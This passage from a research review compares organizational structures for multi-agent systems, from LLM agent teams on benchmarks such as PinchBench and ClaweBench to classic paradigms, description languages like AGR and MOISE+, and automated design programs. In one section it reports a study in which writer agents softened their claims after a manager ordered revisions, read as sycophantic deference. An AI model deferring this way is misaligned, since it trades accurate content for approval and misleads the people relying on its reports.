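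On ClaweBench, the gaps between designs are smaller, at 8 to 12 points, and the seven designs rank in the same order with MiniMax as with Gemini, apart from one tie. The Qin-Han pipeline led with both models, although Fei and colleagues write that the top design differed for every combination of model and benchmark.

They attribute the smaller gaps to the difficulty of the tasks. The number of tasks may also matter, since they ran each combination only once. One task can move a score by 4.3 points on PinchBench and by 1 point on ClaweBench, so luck on a few tasks can't explain a gap of 60 points.

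### When a reviewer keeps rejecting

Fei and colleagues suggest that gates make a design sensitive to the model. They define gate density as the share of a design's stages that are gates. It is 0.17 (1 of 6 stages) for the Tang design and 0.56 (5 of 9) for the US federal one.

With Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected proposals up to 15 times in a row. Each rejection took two steps, one for the review and one for the revision, so about 15 rejections used up the program's 32-step limit. The group reached that limit on 18 of the 23 tasks. It averaged 26.7 steps and 89,000 tokens per task, while a single Kimi agent used 4,000 tokens. With MiniMax, whose proposals satisfied the reviewer sooner, the same design took 5.9 steps.

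Gate density doesn't predict whether a design gets stuck. The US federal design has more than three times the gate density of the other gated design, yet it never got stuck because a rejection ended the task. As a result, 12 of its 23 tasks with MiniMax scored zero. What happens after a rejection matters more here than the number of reviewers, though two gated designs are too few to separate the two effects.

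The loop also explains the cost better than the low score. A single Kimi agent with no reviewer scored 21.7 percent, against 21.6 for the Tang design, and each scored zero on 18 tasks. Four other designs that never looped scored zero on 20 or 21 tasks. Kimi thus failed most of PinchBench in almost any arrangement, yet it had the best average of the three models on ClaweBench. Fei and colleagues infer that the two benchmarks test different abilities. A fault in the software that connects Kimi to its tools could produce the same pattern, and part of the model's apparent effect would then come from that software.

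Their software includes a guard that forces an approval after a set number of rejections. It was evidently off in the Tang runs, or its limit was too high to help. Turning it on or lowering its limit could therefore have removed most of the extra cost without changing the structure.

### Was structure the only thing that varied?

Fei and colleagues describe the design as the only variable, since the models and the program that ran them stayed the same. But the seven designs differ in more than their message patterns. Each has between 5 and 10 agents, and each agent has a written persona based on its historical role. The Athenian voters, for example, have political leanings such as fiscal conservatism. The Qin-Han and Edo designs also have a monitor that watches the work and can issue warnings or force decisions. Any of these differences may be responsible when the Tang design beats the Edo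 design.

The three plain pipelines allow a partial check because they share a message pattern and have no gates. With Kimi, the best design on PinchBench (Mongol, 67.3 percent) and the worst (Soviet, 8.7 percent) are both plain pipelines. They differ by one agent, one stage and the wording of their roles, so the largest gap between designs on this model arose without a change in message pattern. With the other two models, the pipelines' scores differed by about 20 points.

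A cleaner experiment would keep each message pattern but swap the personas, or give all seven designs the same neutral instructions. If the rankings changed, that would count against the claim that the message pattern determines performance.

### A manager who can send work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) came closer to changing one thing at a time. Its groups of agents wrote business reports on gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Each group had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, all working from a shared record.

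In the flat group, the manager passed work along and could comment, but its instructions barred it from rejecting anything. In the hierarchical group, the manager could order a worker to redo a task, up to twice per report. Agachan and colleagues call this power loop-back authority. They ran both groups on 43 laptops and assigned five models to the roles at random, using the same assignment for both groups on each laptop. The five models also graded the reports from 1 to 5.

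The flat groups scored higher overall on 28 laptops and the hierarchical groups on 14, with one tie. The hierarchical groups used 51.5 percent more tokens. Quality differed by just under a tenth of a point for both usefulness and clarity, and the clarity result depended on which judges were included. A blind comparison of 20 pairs of reports by two people was also inconclusive. One preferred the flat report in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19.

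The drafts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's taste. The hierarchical writer's first draft matched the flat group's report in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". After the manager ordered a revision, the second draft had about two more hedging words per 1,000. The final hierarchical reports had 5.03 per 1,000 and the flat ones 3.30. The typical revision kept 88 percent of the earlier draft, so the writers mostly left the analysis alone and softened the claims. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its authority, the reports were no worse than the flat group's.

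Agachan and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whoever instructs or corrects them. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so the deference came from the model. By contrast, the agents in So and Durfee's tree would have returned the same sum however their manager phrased the request. An order to a language model becomes part of the text it uses to write its answer, so the same authority link can have effects that no older theory of hierarchies included.

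This reading has two problems. The flat groups never revised their reports, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being ordered to revise from the effect of revising. Adding a group whose writer could accept or decline a colleague's suggestions would help separate them. Hedging may also be correct when a claim about a laptop rests on as few as five reviews. The judges penalized the revised reports as padded, but they didn't check whether the softer claims were more accurate.

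The paper advises letting a manager reject work only when it can verify what is wrong. The experiment supports only the warning against unverifiable criticism, because 85 of the 86 reports were fully correct on the laptops' specifications, the part anyone could check, which left the manager almost nothing to fix. The advice does fit Kim and colleagues' account of finance questions, where the orchestrator's checking seemed to help. If the advice is right, a manager's value depends on how easily the task's output can be checked and how readily the model defers.

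### When a team needs a leader

Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, tested whether a leader improves a discussion among three agents. The agents first answered each question independently, and a majority vote gave a starting answer. They then either talked without direction or followed one of three leaders, named after styles in management theory:

- The transactional leader compares answers with a standard and accepts them or asks for revisions.
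- The transformational leader sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line to explore.
- The situational leader reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and closes it when they agree.

Kwak tested three models on four sets of tasks and made 36 comparisons between a leader and the starting vote across the 12 combinations. Only two showed a clear gain, both with Llama 4 Scout judging social norms. The transformational leader added 5.7 points and the situational leader 8.7. Of the two, only the situational leader also showed a clear gain over undirected discussion, at 8.0 points.

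To see why gains are rare, let w be the share of starting votes that are wrong. Let r be the share of wrong votes that the discussion corrects, and b the share of right votes that it spoils. The discussion then changes accuracy by

w·r − (1 − w)·b.

On social norms with the situational leader, 57 percent of Llama's initial votes were wrong (w = 0.57). Llama corrected 28.5 percent of those (r = 0.285) and spoiled 18 percent of the right ones (b = 0.18), for a gain of nearly 9 points. On the same questions, Gemma 4 started with even more wrong votes (w = 0.61), but it corrected only 4 percent of them and spoiled 8 percent of the right ones, so it lost slightly less than a point. The value of a leader therefore depended on the model, even on the same task.

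The situational leader had r = 0.140 and b = 0.041, averaged over all 12 combinations. It therefore helped overall only if more than b/(r + b), or about 23 percent, of the starting votes were wrong.

A leader does not always help when first answers are unreliable. On hard competition mathematics, Llama's starting votes were wrong 40 percent of the time and Gemma's 22 percent. Undirected discussion corrected 41 percent of Llama's wrong votes and 76 percent of Gemma's, while the situational leader corrected only 28 and 39 percent. Kwak suggests that a wrong number tends to become apparent under scrutiny. The leader had nothing left to add, and its intervention lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for Llama and 8.8 for Gemma. A leader thus helps only if the first answers are often wrong and the agents can correct them but would not do so on their own.

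These conditions match contingency theory, in which capable subordinates make a leader unnecessary, but the positive evidence comes from one combination in twelve. Kwak also tested the account on 24 settings and found that the leader's advantage in correcting wrong votes predicted its gain over undirected discussion, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the formula for the gain includes the correction rate r. A designer would also have to run the system with and without a leader to measure the advantage. The share of wrong starting votes is easier to estimate beforehand, but its correlation with the gain was only 0.32, which could be due to chance.

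How the leader chose its actions mattered as well as its position. On the same items, the situational leader corrected 13.3 percent of wrong votes, while a leader that chose among the same actions at random corrected 0.9 percent. When an ordinary language model coordinated the agents with free-form messages, Gemma's accuracy fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points on all four sets of tasks. A study that tested only one of these leaders could have reported that leaders help, do nothing or do harm.

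### Rewriting the instructions

A designer can also change the agents' behavior by rewriting their prompts. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) measured how much this helps different structures, using the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for all of them. Its optimizer runs the group on practice tasks, then a larger model reads the transcripts and rewrites one agent's instructions at a time.

On API-Bank, a test of calling software tools correctly, a chain of agents rose from 61 to 70 percent after optimization while a centralized group fell from 77 to 72, so the centralized group's lead shrank from 16 points to 2. On HotpotQA, a single agent went from third place with 26 percent to first with 39 after optimization, while the chain went from first with 29 percent to third with 28.

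On seven of the nine tasks, however, the best of the four multi-agent structures was still the best after optimization, alone or tied. Optimization could also lower accuracy. An independent group, whose agents voted on the answer without communicating, fell from 76 to 60 percent on mathematics problems. The optimizer had kept the new prompts because they did better on 25 validation tasks, where a single lucky answer adds 4 percentage points. With different validation tasks, it might have chosen other prompts and produced another ranking.

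The software framework made a bigger difference than most of the optimization. Before any tuning, a chain built in the CrewAI framework scored 53 percent on graduate-level science questions, 58 on mathematics and 60 on BFCL, a test of function calls. A chain built in LangGraph scored 75, 74 and 84 with the same model. Optimization raised the CrewAI chain's BFCL score to 84, which suggests that its default instructions, not the chain structure, caused the low score on that test.

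Prompts and structure are also hard to separate. In a centralized group that repaired software, one worker was originally instructed to search the code and not to edit files. An optimizer rewrote those instructions, dropping the ban and listing a tool for overwriting files. The manager still exchanged messages with the same workers, but Horling and Lesser count roles as part of an organization, so by their definition the optimizer had changed the organization.

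### How much belongs to the domain

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that allow a rough answer. The team ran five structures with five models on five benchmarks, using the same initial prompts for every model. Four are the familiar independent, centralized, sequential and decentralized structures. In the fifth, called dynamic, a selector chooses which role acts next.

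For each pairing of a model and a benchmark, one can calculate how far each structure scored above or below the average of the five. A standard analysis of variance then divides the variation in these 125 differences as follows:

- About a third comes from structures that do better or worse across the board. The dynamic structure had the highest average with every model.
- About 29 percent comes from structures that suit some benchmarks better than others.
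- About 13 percent comes from structures that suit some models better than others.
- The remaining quarter belongs to particular combinations of structure, model and benchmark, and to luck.

By this measure, the domain matters about twice as much as the model. This estimate comes from one set of experiments, in which the weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, accounts for 45 percent of all the variation. Its best and worst structures averaged 16.4 points apart, and this gap narrowed steadily as the models got stronger, to 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The ranking of structures on a single benchmark can still change considerably between models. On competition mathematics, the sequential structure ranked first of the five with Qwen3.5-27B and fourth with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

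*AdaptOrch* (2026) argues that as the leading models become equally good, the choice of structure will matter more than the choice of model. Results from Cai and colleagues partly support this. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the stronger Pro version added 0.5 to 2.0 points, depending on the structure, while changing the structure could make a difference of 3.7 to 5.0 points. But the argument depends on the effect of structure staying large as models improve, and in these experiments the effect shrank with the stronger model.

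Prompts were the same for every model in this comparison, so the estimate leaves out their effect. Cai and colleagues tested one aspect of this effect. A centralized group averaged 70.4 percent when they chose its prompts and models together, and 66.4 percent when they fixed the prompts first and assigned models afterwards. This 4-point difference within a single structure is as large as the gap between the best and worst structures on the strongest model. In Bai and Shi's scores, two multi-agent structures differed by an average of 5.6 points on the same task before optimization, and optimizing a structure moved its score up or down by an average of 3.5 points.

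*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) attributes many disagreements between studies to groups of agents using more tokens than the single agents they beat, and others to the choice of tasks. *PACE* (2026) pooled comparisons between groups and single agents. Against its tougher single-agent baselines, groups scored lower on average with all five kinds of structure, in all four domains and with both types of model. Groups may still have done better on particular tasks, but these averages give no sign that any whole domain favors them when the baseline is strong.

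The domain therefore affects which structure is best, probably more than the model does. Prompts, frameworks and budgets can produce differences of similar size, and most comparisons don't control for them. Researchers have begun to build systems that choose a structure to suit the model and its tools, as in *CARD* (2026). No experiment covered here varied structure, task, model and prompts together, so exactly how much each contributes is still unknown.

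## Why there are so many models: overlapping categories and rival description languages

Two systems of the same type can perform very differently. The Soviet and Mongol pipelines, for example, scored 59 points apart with the same model on the same tasks. Two types with different names can also describe nearly the same system. If many paradigms overlap like this, the surveys' list of ten overstates how many alternatives a designer has.

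### Nine paradigms on five axes

One can look for duplicates by asking the same five questions about every paradigm: who holds authority, whose goals count, how long the group lasts, who may enter, and how information flows. Horling and Lesser discuss most of these features, but one paradigm at a time. The table puts the typical forms side by side. "Varies" means that the definition does not specify an answer. Compound organizations have no row because their values come from their parts.

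| Paradigm | Authority | Goals | Duration | Entry | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | One manager over each agent | Common | Varies | Assigned | Up and down the tree |
| Holarchy | Members cede part of it to the larger unit | Common | Varies | Assigned | Up and down, with some links across |
| Matrix | Several managers over one agent | Those of several managers | Varies | Assigned | To and from several managers |
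| Federation | Members cede part of it to an intermediary | Varies | Long | Varies | Through the intermediary |
| Team | Members hold it jointly | Common | One goal | Assigned | Among members |
| Coalition | Each agent keeps its own | Members' own | One goal | Members choose | Among members |
| Congregation | Each agent keeps its own | Members' own | Long | Members choose | Among members |
| Society | Each agent keeps its own, within shared rules | Members' own | Long | Open | As the rules allow |
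| Market | Each agent keeps its own, within the auction's rules | Members' own | Long | Open | Bids and prices |

A team and a market differ on all five axes, so nobody is likely to confuse them, but a hierarchy and a holarchy differ on only two, and only by degree. Fox's uniform hierarchy already lets lower levels make decisions, and designers often add direct links between the branches of a tree. Horling and Lesser write that once a hierarchy allows some lower-level decisions and some links between branches, the terms "hierarchy" and "holarchy" are almost interchangeable.

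In the table, a coalition and a congregation differ only in how long they last, and even that difference can disappear. If the four delivery companies share trucks this Friday, they have formed a coalition. If they also meet every Friday to see who can share with whom, they are a congregation as well, although nothing about any single Friday has changed. Some researchers have proposed long-term coalitions based on trust. The table leaves out a difference in purpose, which is that a coalition forms for a particular task and a congregation does not.

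The holarchy and the federation look further apart in the table because a holarchy can have many levels. But if a holarchy has only one level and each holon has a head that deals with outsiders, the holon's members cede some autonomy and communicate with the outside through one agent, which is how a federation is defined. Horling and Lesser also note this resemblance.

Markets and societies overlap in another way. Many markets are societies whose members exchange bids and prices, but a contract net among one company's own computers is a market closed to outsiders.

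Researchers have also coined names that are not in the table. Griffiths proposed the "clan", which closely parallels the congregation. A "virtual organization" resembles coalitions and congregations and has many of the benefits of a federation. Horling and Lesser call the "network organization", or "adhocracy", popular but do not include it among their paradigms. It looks like a team without the strong commitments.

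One system can have several of these names at once. Horling and Lesser present the radar network both as a matrix organization and as a compound organization whose sectors are federations. The agents that mediate conflicts between track managers form a second, weaker federation. No single name is the correct one for the network, because each describes relationships among some of its agents, and a system can contain many such relationships.

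### How Horling and Lesser explain the overlap

Horling and Lesser deliberately chose extreme or highly constrained examples to make the categories easier to tell apart. When researchers add features and relax assumptions to make a paradigm more widely useful, the results are harder to classify. Horling and Lesser argue that different paradigms evolving towards a common form is further evidence that the form is useful.

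The argument relies on an analogy with biology, where similar traits in unrelated species suggest that the traits solve a common problem. That inference works because the species evolved separately, but researchers may have copied one another. The convergence would be stronger evidence if groups with little contact had converged, or if systems performed better after converging.

The overlap is consistent with the popularity of hierarchies, teams, coalitions and markets among researchers. Any two of these four differ clearly on at least two axes, while each of the other five closely resembles another paradigm. Holarchies and matrix organizations resemble hierarchies, federations resemble holarchies, congregations resemble coalitions, and societies resemble markets. By this reading, the nine paradigms form about four groups.

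A small difference can still matter. A matrix differs from a hierarchy mainly in allowing more than one manager, but two track managers that need the same sensor require that feature. The older list also remains in use. Moore, writing about hierarchical systems in 2025, still names hierarchies and holarchies as separate paradigms.

### Centralized and decentralized as ends of a scale

If paradigms blend into one another, a scale could replace the categories. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a scale, in which a number d, from 0 to 1, sets how much the agents decide for themselves. The study ran the same five agents, all using the model Qwen3-Next-80B, at every setting.

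At d = 0, a controller plans the whole task, chooses an agent for each step and reviews the result. At d = 1, the task goes to a network in which the agent that holds it may do it, split it or pass it to another agent. Between these ends, a coordinator first cuts the task into pieces and sends each piece at random to the controller or the network:

- For d up to 0.5, the pieces are small, and each has a probability of 2d of going to the network.
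- For d above 0.5, the pieces are larger, and the probability is 2d − 1.

For example, the network gets about 80 percent of the small pieces at d = 0.4 and about 20 percent of the large ones at d = 0.6.

Peng and colleagues tried 15 values of d on five sets of questions. They used one set, MMLU-Pro, twice to compare two different memories that the agents carried from earlier training, which made six tests in total. They ran each test two or three times for each value of d. No value was best on all six tests, and on five of them the highest average came from a value between the lowest and highest tried.

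Peng and colleagues warn against reading this as a case for mixing the two forms. Their scores for settings where one side did all or nearly all of the work show why. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Whole task: controller | Whole task: network | Large pieces: controller | Large pieces: network | Small pieces: controller | Small pieces: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
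| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 88.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9 | 48.1 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory from BBH | 66.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory from MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 58.6 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| R-Bench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 69.8 |
| SMFR (problems with two investors) | 24.3 | 4.2 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 41.1 | 34.4 |

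Cutting up the task often mattered more than who coordinated the pieces. On BBH, the controller's score rose from 21.7 to 75.0 percent when the coordinator gave it small pieces instead of the whole task. The coordinator also assembled the final answer, so Peng and colleagues cannot attribute the whole gain to the cutting. At four of the five winning values of d, one side did practically everything, although one of these tied with an even split. The other was on AIME, where sending a fifth of the large pieces to the network scored 66.7 percent, against 65.9 when the controller had nearly all of them, a difference of less than one of the 90 problems.

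The comparison of controller and network bears on both explanations for the many models. On BBH, the network won at every piece size. On AIME and SMFR, the controller won at every size, though by only two points on AIME with small pieces. The winner therefore differed between these domains, and changing the implementation did not alter that. On R-Bench-T, the winner depended on the size of the pieces, which is a design choice unrelated to the domain.

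The network may have won on BBH partly because its agents had memories of similar questions. The agents had trained on 634 other BBH questions, and the network's agents could look up similar past cases, whereas the controller mainly used records of which agents had succeeded. But memory from MMLU-Pro didn't help the network on that benchmark, where its score on whole tasks also differed by about 36 points between the two runs.

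Memory had a clearer effect on which agents did the work. Peng and colleagues measured how differently the controller and the network divided work among the five agents, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. On MMLU-Pro, the difference was about 0.58 with memory from BBH. It was only 0.015 with memory from MMLU-Pro, which means that two organizations that seem like opposites divided the work almost identically.

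The scale also has a break in the middle. At d = 0.5, the network handles every piece, and the pieces are small. At d = 0.5001, the controller handles nearly every piece, and the pieces are large. On BBH, this step lowered accuracy from 88.3 to 74.7 percent. The number d combines how finely to divide the work with who coordinates each part, which a designer can choose separately. Like the two categories it replaced, the single scale hides that these are separate choices.

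### AGR: agents, groups and roles

Designers can instead write down each choice separately in an organizational description language, a formal notation for the roles, groups and rules of an agent organization. There are many of these languages too. In *Modelling Dimensions for Agent Organizations*, Coutinho, Sichman and Boissier name nine proposals, including one by Horling and Lesser, and say their list is incomplete.

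*From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) presents one of the smallest models, AGR, which stands for agent, group and role. Every agent belongs to at least one group and plays at least one role in it, and two agents may exchange messages only if they share a group. Ferber and colleagues wanted to correct a weakness of the agent platforms of the time. Any agent could contact any other, so each had to check whom it was dealing with, and a dishonest agent could easily misuse the system.

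Under the rule about messages, an outsider cannot ask a group's members to let it in. Ferber and colleagues solve this problem with a second group, open to anyone, where the outsider meets a gatekeeper that belongs to both groups and can authorize it to join.

AGR does not describe how agents think, so an agent may be as simple as an ant or as clever as a person, provided that it plays its role. A designer can also set two kinds of constraint between roles. A correspondence means that agents playing one role automatically play another, and a dependence means that an agent may play one role only if it also plays another. In Ferber and colleagues' example, the director of a laboratory must also be a researcher there.

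In AGR, a designer can model a delivery depot as a group with roles for one dispatcher, up to three packers and up to two drivers. The designer can add a protocol for handing over parcels, in which a driver asks for a parcel and a packer confirms it. A correspondence can make each depot's dispatcher a representative in a company-wide group, so dispatchers at different depots can talk to each other but their drivers cannot.

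In AGR, a designer can't state that the dispatcher has authority over the drivers, that someone must pack a parcel before a driver can deliver it, or that drivers must work on weekdays. The designer could draw a diagram in which the driver's messages come after the packer's, but this shows only a possible order of events and doesn't make anyone responsible for the packing. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave goals, norms and obligations to later papers.

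### MOISE+: structure, plans and obligations

*A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002), published a year earlier, introduces MOISE+, a language that covers much of what is missing. In MOISE+, a designer writes three specifications.

The first, for structure, contains groups and roles with minimum and maximum numbers, and three kinds of link between roles. An acquaintance link lets one agent keep information about another, a communication link also lets it send messages, and an authority link also lets it give orders. An agent may hold two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible. In the depot, the dispatcher has authority links to packers and drivers, who have communication links to each other.

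The second specification contains plans, which break a goal into smaller ones. For the depot, the plan could be

deliver = (pack ‖ plan route), drive, (hand over | leave with neighbor).

The sign ‖ means two goals can proceed in parallel, a comma means one must follow the other, and | means exactly one of the two is needed. The designer then groups the goals into missions. Packing is one mission, planning the route is another, and the last three goals make up the driving mission. An agent that accepts a mission commits to all of that mission's goals but pursues each one only when the preceding goals have been achieved. A plan can also have a success rate, which the system updates as it gains experience.

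The third specification connects the other two by stating which roles may or must accept which missions, and when. Here the dispatcher has permission to start a delivery. Once it does, packers must accept the packing mission and drivers the driving mission, on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Hübner and colleagues call this specification deontic, meaning it concerns duties and permissions.

The two languages handle the depot's rules as follows.

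| Rule | AGR | MOISE+ |
|---|---|---|
| One dispatcher, at most three packers | Limits on roles | Limits on roles |
| Drivers may not message each other | Only by splitting the group | No link between drivers |
| The dispatcher gives orders to drivers | No | Authority link |
| Nobody is both packer and driver | No | Default, unless declared compatible |
| Packing comes before driving | Only as an order of messages | Plan |
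| Drivers must work on weekdays | No | Obligation with a time limit |
| What driver and packer tell each other at handover | Protocol | No |

The last row shows the reverse, since the 2002 version of MOISE+ specifies who may communicate but not how a conversation proceeds, so neither language can express everything the other can.

Hübner and colleagues argue that an organization needs both structure and plans. If the depot has only plans and a road closure makes them all useless, the organization gives the agents no guidance. If it has only roles, the agents must work out how to cooperate for every parcel and may forget a good solution afterwards. Keeping structure and plans separate also makes changes easier. If the company replaces neighbors with parcel lockers, the designer rewrites the plan and perhaps some obligations, while the roles stay the same.

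They present the benefit as a hypothesis and support it with a specification of a soccer team, not a measurement. They also concede that an organization can make a system less flexible, and they don't cover whether agents will follow the rules. New languages typically arise when a research group finds something that the existing ones can't express and adds it, as they did with shared plans, which the earlier language MOISE lacked. This is a good reason for a new language, but it increases the number of languages without showing which features improve a system's work.

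### OperA and electronic institutions

Two further languages are meant for societies, whose members may come from different designers. Horling and Lesser describe one of them, Virginia Dignum's OperA, which has three models. The organizational model defines roles, norms and permitted interactions before any agent arrives. The social model records which agents have taken on which roles, and the interaction model records what they have agreed to do, with rewards and penalties. Contracts support the social and interaction models.

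If the depot hired outside couriers, OperA's organizational model would define the role of driver. A social contract would state that a certain courier's agent plays that role from March, and an interaction contract that it will deliver a certain parcel by noon or pay a penalty. MOISE+ also separates a specification from the agents that fill its roles, but in OperA an agent can negotiate its own terms.

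ISLANDER, by Marc Esteva and colleagues, describes electronic institutions, in which agents interact only through prescribed exchanges. Each exchange is called a scene and has its own roles and protocol, and the designer links the scenes into a network. For example, couriers might have to go through a registration scene before bidding for parcels in an auction scene, and winners might then have to go to a payment scene. They could not skip payment, because the network would have no path around it.

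In *A Landscape of Agent Systems for the Real World*, Dignum and Dignum (2006) explain when this much control is useful by comparing what designers build into the agents and what into their surroundings in different types of system. In an ordinary multi-agent system, one designer controls the agents and gives them their goals and protocols. In an agent organization, such as one modeled in OperA, the common goals and the rules of interaction are outside the agents, which can also have goals of their own. An electronic institution ignores the agents' own goals and allows only the behavior it prescribes, so it suits agents that nobody can trust. Its goals are usually soft, such as fairness, and Dignum and Dignum point out that it can be fair even if no exchange takes place. The depot could therefore use an institution to hire couriers fairly but would need something else to ensure that they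 deliver its parcels.

Like Peng and colleagues, Dignum and Dignum describe the types as points on a continuous scale. Their scale concerns who builds in the rules, while Peng and colleagues' scale concerns how the agents share the work. Dignum and Dignum conclude that most approaches serve different sectors and are not competitors, though people often assume they compete.

### Comparing the languages

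Coutinho and colleagues compare description languages on four dimensions: structure, interaction, functions (goals and plans) and norms. The four languages can be compared on these dimensions.

| Language | Structure | Interaction | Functions | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGR | Roles and groups | Protocols | None | None |
| MOISE+ | Roles, groups and links | None | Plans and missions | Permissions and obligations |
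| OperA | Roles | Agreed interactions | Objectives | Norms and contracts |
| ISLANDER | Roles | Networks of scenes | None | Rules on what agents may and must do |

Coutinho and colleagues add four complementary dimensions: the environment, performance evaluation, change over time, and the meaning of terms in a given domain. They use these dimensions to find correspondences between languages, which would help a designer translate an organization from one language to another. In *A Logic for Agent Organizations*, Dignum and Dignum pursue a similar aim with a formal model general enough to compare existing models.

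Translation is harder than the table suggests, because the same word can mean different things. A role in AGR is an agent's position in a group, but in MOISE+ it is a set of constraints that the agent accepts. Even "organization" varies in meaning. Horling and Lesser apply it to any pattern of interaction, while an agent organization in the landscape of systems must have common goals that come from outside the agents.

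Research communities and design methods add to the variety. Abbas and colleagues distinguish one community that studies self-organizing systems from another that studies designed organizations and norms, and the languages above belong mainly to the second. Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum (2005), in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, complained that no design method for complex domains could model both the agents' view and the organization's. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli (2011), in *Adaptive organizational changes in agent-oriented methodologies*, examined how well such methods handled changes to an organization.

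### Sorting the variety

Two organizational models are real alternatives if a system that follows one cannot be redescribed as following the other without changing what some agent does, and if one system cannot use both at once. A designer must then choose between them, and it matters whether anyone has measured the consequences.

| Kind of variety | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Different names for one thing | Redescribing the system changes nothing | Flat holarchy and federation; clan and congregation |
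| Different scope | One system can use both | Protocols in AGR and plans in MOISE+; an institution for hiring and a hierarchy for delivering |
| Real difference in use | The designer must choose, and conditions change which choice is better | One manager or several for a scarce sensor; separate or pooled agents as messages become cheaper |
| Choice never compared | The designer must choose, and nobody has measured the effect | How much autonomy a holon should have; whether agents may combine roles by default |

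Much of the overlap between paradigms comes from using different names for the same kind of organization, and much of the rivalry between description languages comes from differences in what they cover. These differences add to the number of models without giving a designer more options. They also don't support the claim that different domains need different organizations, because a single depot can use a market to hire couriers and a hierarchy to deliver parcels.

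The real differences between models usually depend on a checkable condition, such as how easily an agent can be copied or who designed it. Agents built by strangers need enforceable rules, which would only slow down agents built by a single designer. The domain explanation holds in these cases, although the evidence ranges from calculations to single experiments.

Choices that nobody has compared are harder to count because they seldom have names. AGR lets an agent hold several roles unless the designer prevents it, whereas MOISE+ forbids this unless the designer allows it. In the depot, the default determines whether a packer can drive when both drivers are ill. Neither paper tests its default against the other's. The choice of default could have a negligible effect, or one as large as cutting tasks into pieces had in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

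Design guides also lack a rule for matching organizational structures to a system's requirements. PosoMAS's *Task: Identify a Suitable Agent Organisation*, an instruction page for one design method, directs designers to Horling and Lesser's catalogue and asks them to pick the structures that suit their system's requirements. The catalogue's own advice is just as general.

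## Choosing and changing the structure automatically

A program could choose the structure, a choice that design guides leave to the designer's judgment. Its performance would also test the two explanations for why there are so many organizational models. If it can predict the best structure from features measured in advance, the variety is orderly, as the domain explanation requires. If its choices stop working on new kinds of task or with new AI models, much is still unsettled. The equation by Kim and colleagues picked the best structure 87 percent of the time, but it was tested only on benchmarks that had also been used to fit it, so that result doesn't show which explanation is right.

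### Systems that reorganize themselves

In 1983, Daniel Corkill and Victor Lesser described a network of problem-solving computers in which each computer made its own moment-to-moment decisions but followed a general plan for which computers should work on what and which results they should share. As a next step, they proposed organizational self-design, in which the network would monitor how well its plan worked, generate alternatives when performance dropped, and adopt a better one. This was still a proposal, since their early experiments used plans that the researchers had written.

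In 1992, Ishida and colleagues described a narrow version of automatic restructuring, in which agents split and merged as demand changed. Each agent used its own workload to decide when to do so, and merging freed computers for other uses. With only two possible moves, there was almost nothing to search. But such a system can change only the number of agents and how they divide the work, so it can't find a different structure, such as one in which agents bid for tasks.

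Splitting also helps only if overload is the problem. Horling, Benyo and Lesser (1999) proposed using a diagnosis program to drive the changes, and tried this in a simulated world of producers, consumers and transporters. When a consumer's goods arrive late, adding a transporter helps if there are too few, but if a producer keeps sending goods to the wrong place, an extra transporter only moves more of them there.

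### Searching for a design

Horling and Lesser later considered whole organizations with ODML, the Organizational Design Modeling Language. A designer writes a template of the permitted structures, such as a sensor reporting to a manager or coordinating with its peers, and formulas for how each structure would perform. A program then generates candidates, calculates their performance and picks the best.

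The number of candidate organizations grows quickly with the number of agents. If each of 36 agents can take any of four coordination roles, there are 4^36, or about 5 × 10^21, possible assignments. ODML reduces the search partly by grouping equivalent designs. If the 36 agents are interchangeable, only the number in each role matters, and 9,139 combinations remain. But radar sensors in different places aren't interchangeable. Horling also showed that finding a suitable organization is NEXP-complete, which means that provably no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

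Sims, Corkill and Lesser (2008), in *Automated organization design for multi-agent systems*, avoided most of the search by giving their program, KB-ORG, the kind of knowledge that human designers use. For a network of radar sensors, its inputs include the expected traffic, the required performance (such as detecting a new vehicle within 3 seconds) and each sensor's abilities. It also receives a tree of goals, a list of roles that can achieve them, and design rules. The program then works as follows:

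1. It picks a role for each goal, starting with the role that its quality formula rates highest.
2. It finds agents to fill each role. For scanning, at least three sensors must be able to see every point.
3. If several agents share a role, it adds the goal of coordinating them and chooses between a manager and discussion among equals. It assumes that a manager's messages grow in proportion to the group's size and those among equals with its square, so equals suit small groups.
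4. If the group needs several managers, it repeats the third step for them.

When a choice leads to a dead end, the program goes back and tries the next best. The output lists each agent's roles and the agents it exchanges information with. The program stops at the first complete design it reaches, so it may miss a better one.

Sims and colleagues varied the conditions and obtained four designs, each within a few seconds.

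| Sensors | Detection limit | Greater cost | Resulting design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 seconds | Messages | Six managers, who coordinate as equals and also verify detections |
| 36 | 3 seconds | Processing load | Six managers as before, but other agents verify detections |
| 36 | 2 seconds | Messages | Six managers under one upper manager |
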